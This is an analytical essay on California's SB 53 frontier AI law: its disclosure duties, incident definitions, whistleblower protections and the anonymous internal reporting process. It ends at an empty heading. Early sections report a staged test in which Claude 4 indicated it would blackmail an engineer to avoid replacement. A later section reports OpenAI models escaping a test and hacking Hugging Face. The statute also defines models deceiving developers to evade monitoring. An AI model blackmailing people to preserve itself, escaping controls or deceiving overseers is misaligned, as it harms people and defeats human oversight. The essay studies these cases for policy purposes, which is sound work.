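# Whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 as a source of evidence about AI risks after release

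## What SB 53 makes developers disclose, and what it leaves out after release

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law about the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of these models to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act. A separate provision covers a plan for a public computing cluster.

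The employee protections matter most where developers' own documents fall short, and those documents may well fall short on misalignment. A misalignment finding is evidence that a model has aims or behavior its developer did not intend, such as deceiving the developer or evading its control. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for a September hearing, describes one such finding from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In a staged test, researchers let Claude 4 learn that it would be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer to avoid replacement. Anthropic reported the result in the model's system card, the technical document a developer publishes with a new model.

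That finding came early enough to be included in the release document. Others come later, for reasons that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains. Developers alone cannot fully understand a technology this new. Thousands of outsiders are willing to probe a model for risks, far more than any company's staff and contractors, but most of them can start only when the model is on the market. Customers also use a general-purpose model in ways that nobody tried in testing. Medicine and aviation have the same difficulty, so governments collect reports of medical complications and aviation near misses long after a product has passed its tests.

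### Which companies the act covers

The act applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on a broad set of data, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a model can cross the threshold after its first version. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

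Outsiders have to estimate the number of operations, and their counts of the models above the threshold differ. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major labs to cross it soon. An undated explainer, *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, counts three models and names the same two companies. Brookings, another think tank, says the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but also says that no existing model meets the threshold. Those two claims can hardly both be right, because a company that has neither trained nor begun to train a model that meets the threshold is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

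A list of two companies is too short in any case, because Anthropic called itself a frontier developer when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the act's requirements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) names twelve companies with published safety policies, but that list is too long to serve as a guide. Companies began publishing such policies voluntarily, and having one does not show how much computing power or revenue a company has.

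As of late 2026, the safest reading is that the act covers OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and very probably Google and Meta. Google and Meta far exceed the revenue threshold, and more than a year has passed since Carnegie expected the other major labs to meet the computing threshold. The definitions may also change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November 2026 study of how to implement the act, still treats the choice of companies as an open design question. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions. The act's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the department to consider how easily outsiders can verify which companies qualify.

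### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

Nearly every duty in the act depends on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model (a foundation model above the computing threshold) will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

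- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something, again without oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, from information that a model outputs if people can find it in much the same form elsewhere, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The law also does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage.

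A critical safety incident is an event that a developer has to report. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what the model does), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
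4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer is the only kind of event that can count as a critical safety incident before anyone is harmed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed certain categories of incident to cases of actual harm in response to the bill's opponents.

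The act's whistleblower provisions define both terms slightly more broadly. They cover foundation models generally, so the model need not exceed the computing threshold, and they include a theft of weights that leads only to property damage.

### The duties, in order

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out its protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. The act does not prescribe what that approach should be. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version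 with a justification.

A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

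"Deploy" here means making a model available to third parties for use, so a company needs no transparency report for a model that only its own staff use. However, a large frontier developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to OES in writing. They are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but the legislature removed that requirement late in the process.

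Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public may also report incidents to OES. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

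SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A large frontier developer that breaks these rules, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

### The gap after release

Suppose SB 53 had already been in force and Anthropic's researchers had run the blackmail test a month after Claude 4's release instead of before it. What would the company have had to disclose?

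SB 53 would probably not require the developer to tell the public about the test result. A transparency report is due when a model is new or substantially modified, and this model would be neither. The act does not require developers to correct a report that was accurate on the day of release. It also largely lets developers decide what "substantially modified" means, though their frameworks must explain how they judge when a change is big enough to need a new report. The test result would not be a critical safety incident either, because nobody was harmed and the researchers had staged the scenario.

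Some other duties might apply to the finding. If Anthropic also used the model internally and assessed what the finding meant for catastrophic risk from that use, it would have to send OES a confidential summary. If the company's framework promised a new assessment or a public notice whenever such evidence appeared, the act would require the company to keep that promise. But the company writes the framework and can leave the promise out. The ban on misleading statements would limit what Anthropic could later claim about the model, but it would not require the company to say anything.

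The gap is smaller for a developer that releases models often, because it must soon publish another transparency report, although that report only has to cover the new model. Companies can also voluntarily publish what they find after release, and the act encourages them to disclose more than the minimum. Still, when millions of people are using a model that hasn't changed, the public may depend on the developer's goodwill to learn what it has found since launch.

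A hack in 2026 showed how high SB 53 sets the bar for an incident. That summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, called that a mistake. Under the act's definitions, a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage counts as an incident only if the model also deceived its own developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to work on.

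There is a reasonable argument for the high bar. Bommasani and colleagues advised the state to start with a narrow, precisely defined set of harms and widen it later, because trivial reports have overwhelmed reporting systems in other fields. They also warned that the criteria should be broad enough to catch unforeseen risks. Following both pieces of advice at once is difficult, and the legislature mostly followed the first. Much of what this choice leaves out is misalignment findings, which are most useful as early warnings, before anyone has been hurt.

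### Why the legislature added whistleblowers

SB 53's pairing of disclosure with whistleblower protections goes back to September 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. That earlier and much stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener would have required safety protocols before training, as well as outside audits. Newsom then convened the working group that produced the California Report. In July 2025 Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the group's recommendations, and his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the group's "trust, but verify" approach by name.

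The state trusts developers to describe the risks and design the safeguards because they know more about their models than anyone else. It also needs to verify what they say, because their accounts may be incomplete or deliberately misleading. Bommasani and colleagues point to tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. They also cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major AI developers on openness. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what the companies did to reduce them.

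Most of what the public learns about a developer's practices comes from the developer, which discloses it by choice, by industry custom or because the law requires it. Employees who become whistleblowers are the exception, and can reveal what the company would rather keep private. In a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former staff of AI companies asked for protection to do this.

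The working group noted that many whistleblower statutes protect people who report illegal acts, but a company can do something dangerous that breaks only its own policy, such as releasing a model without the checks it had promised. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggested that lawmakers consider protecting reports about a broader range of conduct. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks, so skipping a promised check can now violate the act.

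The group also acknowledged that wider protection has drawbacks. Companies have to build more reporting channels, and a careless disclosure can expose trade secrets or help an attacker. The group deliberately did not address how to enforce the protections or how they interact with non-disclosure agreements, so it explains why insiders might know more than the public, but not whether they would come forward.

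The act's findings repeat the group's reasoning almost word for word, but they omit third-party evaluations, which the group's report had named alongside whistleblower protections and public information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. A framework must still describe how the company uses outside assessors, but the act gives outsiders no right to examine a model or the company's records of it, so much of the verifying is left to employees.

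## Who is protected, for reporting what, and to whom

SB 53's whistleblower rules are in section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code. They cover a report only if the person making it, its subject and its recipient all qualify. Lawyers call such a report a protected disclosure, meaning that the employer may not retaliate for it. An older law, section 1102.5, covers employees in every industry and still provides much of the protection.

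Together, the two sections let any employee of a frontier developer report a violation of the law to the government. Covered employees, a smaller group, can also report a danger that breaks no law. Neither section lists the press or the public as permitted recipients. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, an online copy of the newer section, showed no amendments as of June 2026.

### The covered employee

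A covered employee is an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The act names no job titles, and *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a January 2026 legal analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, describes two ways to read the definition. A broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security, because part of their job is to prevent thefts of model weights, which can be critical safety incidents. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. The institute thinks the act probably covers most people whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide.

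SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which gives a court a reason to choose the broad reading. But an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming now still has to guess whether the act applies, and could lose their job if the guess is wrong.

The definition also leaves out some people who would know about violations. An employee who drafts transparency reports may have no responsibility for critical safety incidents, and so fall outside the chapter that protects disclosures about false transparency reports. That employee would then have to rely on section 1102.5. The chapter and section 1102.5 apply only to people whose employment contracts are under California law, so a frontier developer's staff elsewhere may have no claim under either.

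SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident determines who is a covered employee, not what that employee may report. The Princeton researcher Sophie Luskin (2025) misreads the act in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* when she objects that harm shouldn't have to reach the level of a critical safety incident before an employee can report a concern.

### Violations and dangers

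A covered employee may report two things. The first is a violation of SB 53's disclosure chapter, such as a missing transparency report or a broken promise in the frontier AI framework, even if it put no one at risk. The second is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The danger must meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk, but the employee can report it even if the company has broken no rule.

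In both cases the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows the violation or the danger. A sincere belief without grounds is not enough, but the employee doesn't have to be right. The Institute for Law & AI regards this standard, which section 1102.5 also uses, as favorable to whistleblowers. Luskin is more pessimistic and argues that employees would have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material. That overstates the burden, because employees need good grounds for believing in the risk, not proof of it.

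Still, the grounds have to cover every part of the definition. An employee who discovers that a model will guide users through making a toxin, for example, needs reason to think that the model's help is at expert level and that the toxin could seriously hurt more than 50 people in a single incident. Chemists on the safety team may be able to judge all of this, but a software engineer would find it hard.

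The definition excludes some large harms. The institute gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. Those deaths might not come from a single incident, so the risk might not qualify. A cyberattack of any size also doesn't count if a person directs the model to carry it out, because the act covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. Luskin objects to the exclusion of lawful federal activity and points to the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful and seriously harmed people's health.

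### Who may receive the report

A covered employee can make a protected disclosure to:

- the attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee, such as a manager;
- another covered employee who has the authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The employee may choose among them and doesn't have to raise the matter inside the company first. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process for covered employees.

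The terms "the Attorney General" and "federal authority" are unclear. Luskin asks whether the first means California's attorney general or the United States', but this makes little difference because the US attorney general is a federal authority anyway. The second term is a more serious problem because the act doesn't define it. Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI both doubt that it includes members of Congress, so SB 53 may not protect an AI employee who briefs a senator. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the federal law that followed the Enron accounting scandal, does protect disclosures to members of Congress.

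OES is not on the list, although developers send their incident reports there. Section 1102.5 still protects any employee who reports a violation of law to OES, because it is a government agency. An employee can therefore tell OES that the company failed to report a critical safety incident, but should report a danger that breaks no rule to the attorney general or a federal authority instead.

Covered employees may also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which existed before SB 53. Staff refer each call to the government authority best placed to review it. The law that set up the hotline requires officials to keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis. The institute criticizes SB 53 for having no confidentiality requirement for reports to the state,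 and Luskin makes a similar complaint, but this criticism goes too far when applied to the hotline. Still, the hotline rule gives less assurance about what happens after the initial review, and it doesn't bind a federal agency that receives a report directly.

### Contracts and notices

Section 1107.1 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee for a protected disclosure, and bars any rule, policy or contract that would prevent such a disclosure. Section 1102.5 already prohibited rules and policies of this kind, and SB 53 added contracts. Because the ban covers enforcing a contract as well as signing one, it appears to apply to confidentiality agreements signed before 2026.

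A separate clause bars a developer from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making the reports of other violations of law that section 1102.5 protects. It covers many more subjects, but it mentions only entering into contracts, so its effect on older agreements is less certain. Developers can still use confidentiality agreements for other purposes, including to stop employees from talking to journalists.

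Developers must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. One way is to display a notice in every workplace at all times, give an equivalent notice to new covered employees, and periodically send one to those who work remotely. The other is to write to each covered employee at least once a year and make sure that each one acknowledges the letter. The letter may be more useful than a posted notice, because the company has to decide who is covered before sending it, and anyone who receives it has good evidence that the company considers them covered.

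### What section 1102.5 already protected

Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports information that they have reasonable cause to believe discloses a violation of the law. The employee can report to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the violation. The section also protects testimony to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

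Before SB 53, this was little help to someone worried about an AI model, because few AI safety practices were legal duties. By making many of them compulsory for large frontier developers, SB 53 automatically widened what section 1102.5 covers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, any employee can now report:

- a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk;
- a critical safety incident that the company didn't report in time;
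- a failure to follow the frontier AI framework, or to justify a material change to it;
- a transparency report that is missing or incomplete.

The institute considers this the act's major success, and says employees can for the first time correct their companies' statements about safety frameworks, though only in reports to the authorities. Section 1107.1 states that it doesn't limit the rights of other employees under the older law. Luskin reads the same clause as an admission that SB 53 leaves many AI employees out. Both readings are fair, because employees who are not covered can report violations but get no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

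For covered employees, SB 53's protection for reporting violations mostly repeats what section 1102.5 already gives them. The bill adds a right to report dangers, which industry groups disliked most. In a letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that protection should depend on illegality, so that everyone knows which reports are protected. They wrote that people in research may disagree strongly about what counts as a risk, and that "specific and substantial danger" is a subjective phrase.

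The groups have a point about clarity, since employees also benefit from knowing which reports are protected. But they also claimed that existing law was good enough, and their examples don't support this. One was a California law about unsafe working conditions, which has little to do with the harm a model might do to the public. The other was Sarbanes-Oxley, which they described as protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, trace that standard to the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers only government employees. They add that federal law has used the standard for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up, so it is probably not too vague for California's courts.

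### What an employee can do about retaliation

If a covered employee tells the attorney general that the company skipped a promised safety test, and the company later dismisses the employee, the employee can sue. In the suit, the employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence." The report needn't have been the main factor.

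The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. If the company had mixed motives, or kept poor records of the employee's supposed failings, it will probably lose.

The employee can also ask a court for a temporary injunction, for example to suspend the dismissal while the case continues. The employee only has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The court must also consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal, but it doesn't prevent the company from disciplining the employee for something unrelated. If the employee wins, the court may order the company to pay reasonable attorney's fees.

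The Institute for Law & AI finds that other sections of the Labor Code already give any employee who reports a violation the same shift in the burden of proof and access to injunctions. SB 53 extends both to covered employees who report dangers.

Luskin criticizes SB 53 for setting no deadline for suing and for not mentioning back pay, lost benefits, or compensatory or punitive damages, and expects companies to contest these remedies in court. The act narrows this gap by preserving the remedies in all of California's other laws and letting employees combine them. The institute expects that a whistleblower who sues successfully could recover damages. Luskin acknowledges that California's courts already allow claims for dismissals that violate public policy, but wonders whether those claims survive alongside SB 53. They very likely do, since the act states that its duties don't limit any rights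 or remedies under existing law.

Luskin's point about arbitration is harder to answer because SB 53 doesn't cancel agreements that send employment disputes to a private arbitrator. If a court enforces such an agreement, the employee may still win, but the evidence about the model could stay out of public view.

The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Breaching the disclosure duties, for example by hiding a safety failure, carries a penalty of up to $1 million. That larger penalty doesn't apply to retaliation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The institute recognizes that a private lawsuit is the more credible deterrent because damages could far exceed the fine, but this leaves much of the enforcement to employees who have just lost their salaries.

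### How contractors lost their protection

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summer 2025 analysis described protections for both groups when they reported risks or violations. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the planned coverage as also including "other external collaborators."

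Amendments dated 5 September 2025 removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. In its analysis for a hearing six days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill therefore no longer protected third parties such as auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its flaws). The committee listed this among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. It also warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on the new text.

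It is still unclear who asked for this change. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the law was weaker after lobbying by the tech industry. When the San Francisco Public Press, which published that article, later asked Senator Wiener to explain the late amendments, he said he couldn't recall the details. The newspaper also asked who had taken part, and a spokesperson said the office was unable to answer. A request for legislative records produced only letters to other committees, in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions. Industry pressure is therefore a plausible explanation, but the letters don't show who proposed dropping contractors.

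### Three criticisms of the final law

**Contractors and outside evaluators.** SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude contractors. The Institute for Law & AI calls this a particularly strong limitation, because AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangers and sometimes to fill management roles. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) revisited the bill's late amendments in December, and the San Francisco Public Press (2025) summarized their result as protection limited to "select safety staff".

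Some contractors may have more protection than the act suggests. The institute thinks that those who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue that they are employees. California law presumes that a paid worker is an employee unless the business shows, among other things, that the work lies outside its usual business. The presumption has many exceptions, but it could help a red-teamer whom a developer hires directly. It wouldn't do much for the staff of an outside testing firm, because they already have an employer and the developer can respond to an unwelcome report by ending the firm's contract.

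If the act was meant to protect informed people, it should also have covered outside evaluators, who may have spent weeks testing a model and know more about its dangers than most of the developer's employees. Limiting protection to informed staff is reasonable when it excludes a salesperson who has heard a rumor. The institute expects better-informed reports from people who assess catastrophic risks for a living, because they are well placed to recognize one. A narrow group also means that officials have fewer mistaken reports to sort through and that fewer people have legal cover to pass on trade secrets.

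The Institute for Law & AI calls the 50-person threshold unprecedented and observes that, read literally, a risk of 49 deaths would be too small to report. Luskin finds the threshold arbitrary and hard to prove has been met, and notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the federal law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, protects whistleblowers without requiring a minimum dollar amount.

The threshold is somewhat less strict than these criticisms suggest. Serious injuries and property damage also count, and employees can report a risk before any harm occurs. Sayidali and colleagues write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the threshold, but it also protects reports of violations, which have no minimum level of harm. An employee who believes the company skipped a weapons test it promised in its framework can report that without saying how many people might die.

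A numerical threshold can also help employees. If a model clearly could help someone cause a pandemic, the company can hardly argue that the danger is too small to count. But an employee who sees the first signs of a problem rarely knows whether it could hurt five people or five thousand, and the institute worries that employees in this position will keep quiet. Much of the evidence about new AI models is early and uncertain, so the threshold will probably discourage some of the most useful reports.

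**The public and the press.** The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 doesn't expressly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. There is good reason for caution, because publishing a report that describes exactly how to get a model to help with a biological weapon could cause the harm the employee hoped to prevent. The legislature exempted whistleblowers' reports from public records requests for a similar reason, finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

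But that argument applies mainly to technical details. It is weaker for an employee who wants to tell the public that a company released a model against its own safety team's advice. If the attorney general and the federal authorities take no action, SB 53 does not protect the employee for going public. European law protects such disclosures under certain conditions.

### New York, the European Union and Congress

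Other governments have made different choices about who may report what. The table compares their laws with California's.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1107.1 (SB 53) | Covered employees of frontier developers | Dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's disclosure chapter | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees in every industry | Violations of law | In force |
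| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees; individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
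| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | AI employees; contractors in at least one version | AI-related violations; substantial and specific dangers to public health, safety or national security | Proposed |

According to the Institute for Law & AI, New York's whistleblower law protects reports of a risk of significant harm to even one person. It applies to all industries, so an employee at an AI company doesn't have to work out whether a model or job meets a special definition. The law is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, although there are exceptions, including for imminent danger. Like SB 53, it protects reports to supervisors and public bodies but not to the press.

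The EU Whistleblower Directive protects the widest range of people, including colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation because of their connection to the whistleblower. The institute thinks this protection is especially needed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where partners often both work in AI and one may stay silent to protect the other's job.

The directive also protects some public disclosures. A person may go public if they reported to the authorities and got no appropriate response in time, or immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe the breach is an imminent danger to the public. This addresses the worry about careless leaks better than SB 53 does, because the authorities usually get the first chance to act and a whistleblower they ignore can still go public.

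European whistleblower protection covers reports of breaches of law, and a danger alone is not enough. But a developer of one of the most powerful models may be breaking the law if it ignores a serious danger, because the AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

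Since November 2025, people have also been able to report breaches of the AI Act through an online tool at the European Commission's AI Office. They can stay anonymous and still answer the office's questions. Using the tool would be risky for an employee in San Francisco, though. The directive works through the national laws of EU members, which may not help someone fired in California, and the AI Office isn't among the recipients that section 1107.1 lists.

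Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues call it the most robust protection for AI employees drafted so far, though they think it leaves gaps. The bill would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger, with no minimum number of deaths, and would stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force disputes into arbitration. Luskin adds that it sets out full remedies, which SB 53 doesn't.

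Luskin writes that the bill would protect independent contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues describe their inclusion as an improvement in a later version. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Another bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.

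None of these proposals was law in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues were writing. Supporters will have to reintroduce any that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January 2027, when Democrats will take over the majority. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reported in November that the Chamber of Progress, which had opposed SB 53, is among the groups pressing the incoming Congress for such standards.

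Congress could also weaken California's protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan to override state AI laws for three years. The effect on section 1107.1 would depend on how broadly Congress words the plan. Section 1102.5 would be more likely to survive because it is a general employment law. But if Congress overrode SB 53's disclosure duties, employees could no longer report a breach of them as a violation of state law, and section 1102.5 would lose most of its new value for AI safety.

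## The anonymous internal reporting process

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report concerns anonymously (Labor Code section 1107.1(e)). Employees can use it to report the same dangers and violations that they may take to the attorney general.

### One report, step by step

Suppose a safety researcher believes that the company released a model without running a test it committed to in its framework. On 3 January, the researcher reports this through the internal process. The researcher can stay anonymous and doesn't need proof, only a good-faith belief that the information indicates a violation.

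A company should investigate the reports it receives, although the act never directly orders it to. In the text of the section on FindLaw, a legal reference site, the word "investigation" appears only in the clause about updates, which requires the company to tell the reporter every month the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. A company that never looked into reports would have nothing to put in these updates, and a court would be unlikely to call its process reasonable.

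The company needs a two-way messaging system to update a reporter whose name it doesn't know. Commercial hotlines usually give the reporter a case number and a password. The investigator posts updates and questions to the case, and the reporter logs in to read and answer them. To keep the reporter anonymous, the system has to hide their device and network address from the company, and the reporter should avoid logging in from a work laptop. If the reporter loses the password, the company can keep posting updates, but the reporter can't read them.

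The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A company that briefs its directors on 2 January and again on 30 June has arguably briefed them once in each quarter, so they might first hear about the missing test almost six months after the researcher reported it.

If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. But this exception doesn't forbid sharing the report or stop the accused from running the investigation. It also doesn't mention managers below the level of officer.

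### What the act leaves to the company

The act doesn't require an independent investigator. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the act for not explaining what makes a process "reasonable", and worries that a company could assign investigations to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive whom employees might want to report. The act also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could report every month for a year that the matter is still under review.

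The institute points out that the act does not expressly forbid the company from trying to find out who wrote the report, and that it sets no confidentiality rules for the people who handle reports.

The company also doesn't have to pass the report or its conclusions to the state or the public. Even if the investigation confirms a danger from a catastrophic risk, the company must tell OES only if another part of the act requires it, for example because the investigation uncovered a critical safety incident. From 2027 the attorney general must send the legislature a yearly summary of covered employees' reports that the attorney general has reviewed, so reports that stay inside a company won't appear in it.

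A company that ignores these rules may not risk much. The California Legislature did not include failing to run the internal process among the violations that carry a penalty of up to $1 million. An employee might be able to sue, because courts can award attorney's fees for a successful action over any violation of section 1107.1, but someone who wants an anonymous channel is unlikely to want to sue in their own name. The larger penalty could still apply if a company promises an anonymous channel in its frontier AI framework and doesn't provide one, because it would then have failed to follow the framework.

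### Good faith and reasonable cause

An employee needs only good faith to use the process. To be protected from retaliation, the employee also needs reasonable cause, which means some factual grounds.

If the researcher searched the team's stored test results and found none for this model, they probably have reasonable cause. If they only heard about the missing test at lunch and sincerely believed it, they have good faith but may not have reasonable cause. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an employee with only good faith has used the process properly, but has no claim under section 1107.1(a) if the company discovers who they are and punishes them.

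The process sensibly accepts half-formed worries, because a company should want to hear them early. There seems to be less reason for the law to let the company punish someone who submits one honestly, since a mistaken internal report takes some staff time but exposes no trade secrets.

Section 1107.1(a) may have another gap. It protects internal reports to managers and to covered employees with authority to investigate, but it doesn't mention the anonymous process. If a compliance officer or an outside hotline firm receives a report about a danger, the company might argue that the recipient belongs to neither group. The argument would probably fail, because the institute reads the act as protecting people who are entitled to use the channel, and courts must interpret the act liberally.

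Anonymity can also make a retaliation claim harder to win. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the company can argue that it did not know who wrote the report.

### How many people could have written it?

Suppose the company has 3,000 employees, 150 of them covered, and only six worked closely enough on the model's tests to know that one is missing. The report's content then narrows the people who could have written it from 150 to six, without the company having to trace anyone's computer. If all six are equally likely to have written it, each has a 17% chance of being the author.

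A manager will rarely think that everyone who knew about a problem is equally likely to have reported it. Suppose six employees knew about a missing test. One of them complained about it in a meeting, and the manager considers this person five times as likely to file a report as each of the others. The chance that this person filed the report is then 5 in 10, or 50%. If all 150 covered employees had known about the test, the chance would be 5 in 154, or about 3%.

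Anonymity therefore protects people least when they have already raised the problem openly, as most companies ask them to do first. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to identify reporters, especially if only covered employees can use the channel. Opening the channel to everyone would help when the problem is widely known, such as a missing transparency report. It wouldn't help here, because it wouldn't add anyone to the six possible reporters.

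Telling more staff about test results would help more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic commits to sharing summaries of its evaluations with staff, and that OpenAI lets employees request summaries of test results. But a request may leave a record, and a summary might not show that a test is missing.

The quarterly briefing also puts anonymity at risk, because the act requires companies to share "the disclosures" with officers and directors, some of whom may recognise the author from the details. An investigator could remove those details first, but a report often can't be checked without them.

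### What the companies have published

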